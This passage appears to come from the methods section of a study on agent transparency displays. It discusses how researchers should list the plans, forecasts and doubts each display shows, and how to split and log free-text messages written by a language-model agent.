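The list shows that display C added both a forecast and a doubt about the hazard, which the label "Level 3" would have hidden. A difference between B and C could therefore come from either addition. The list should also give the time at which each item appeared and anything participants learned about the agent in training, because participants who were taught a rule in a briefing can interpret a fact on the screen as a reason.

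Listing takes more care when the agent writes its own messages. A language model might produce "I'm crossing the field because fog will probably slow us down on the road", which contains a plan, a reason, a forecast and a doubt in one sentence. The researcher would have to divide it into separate claims before listing them. The wording could also differ between participants, so the researcher would need to log what each person saw.
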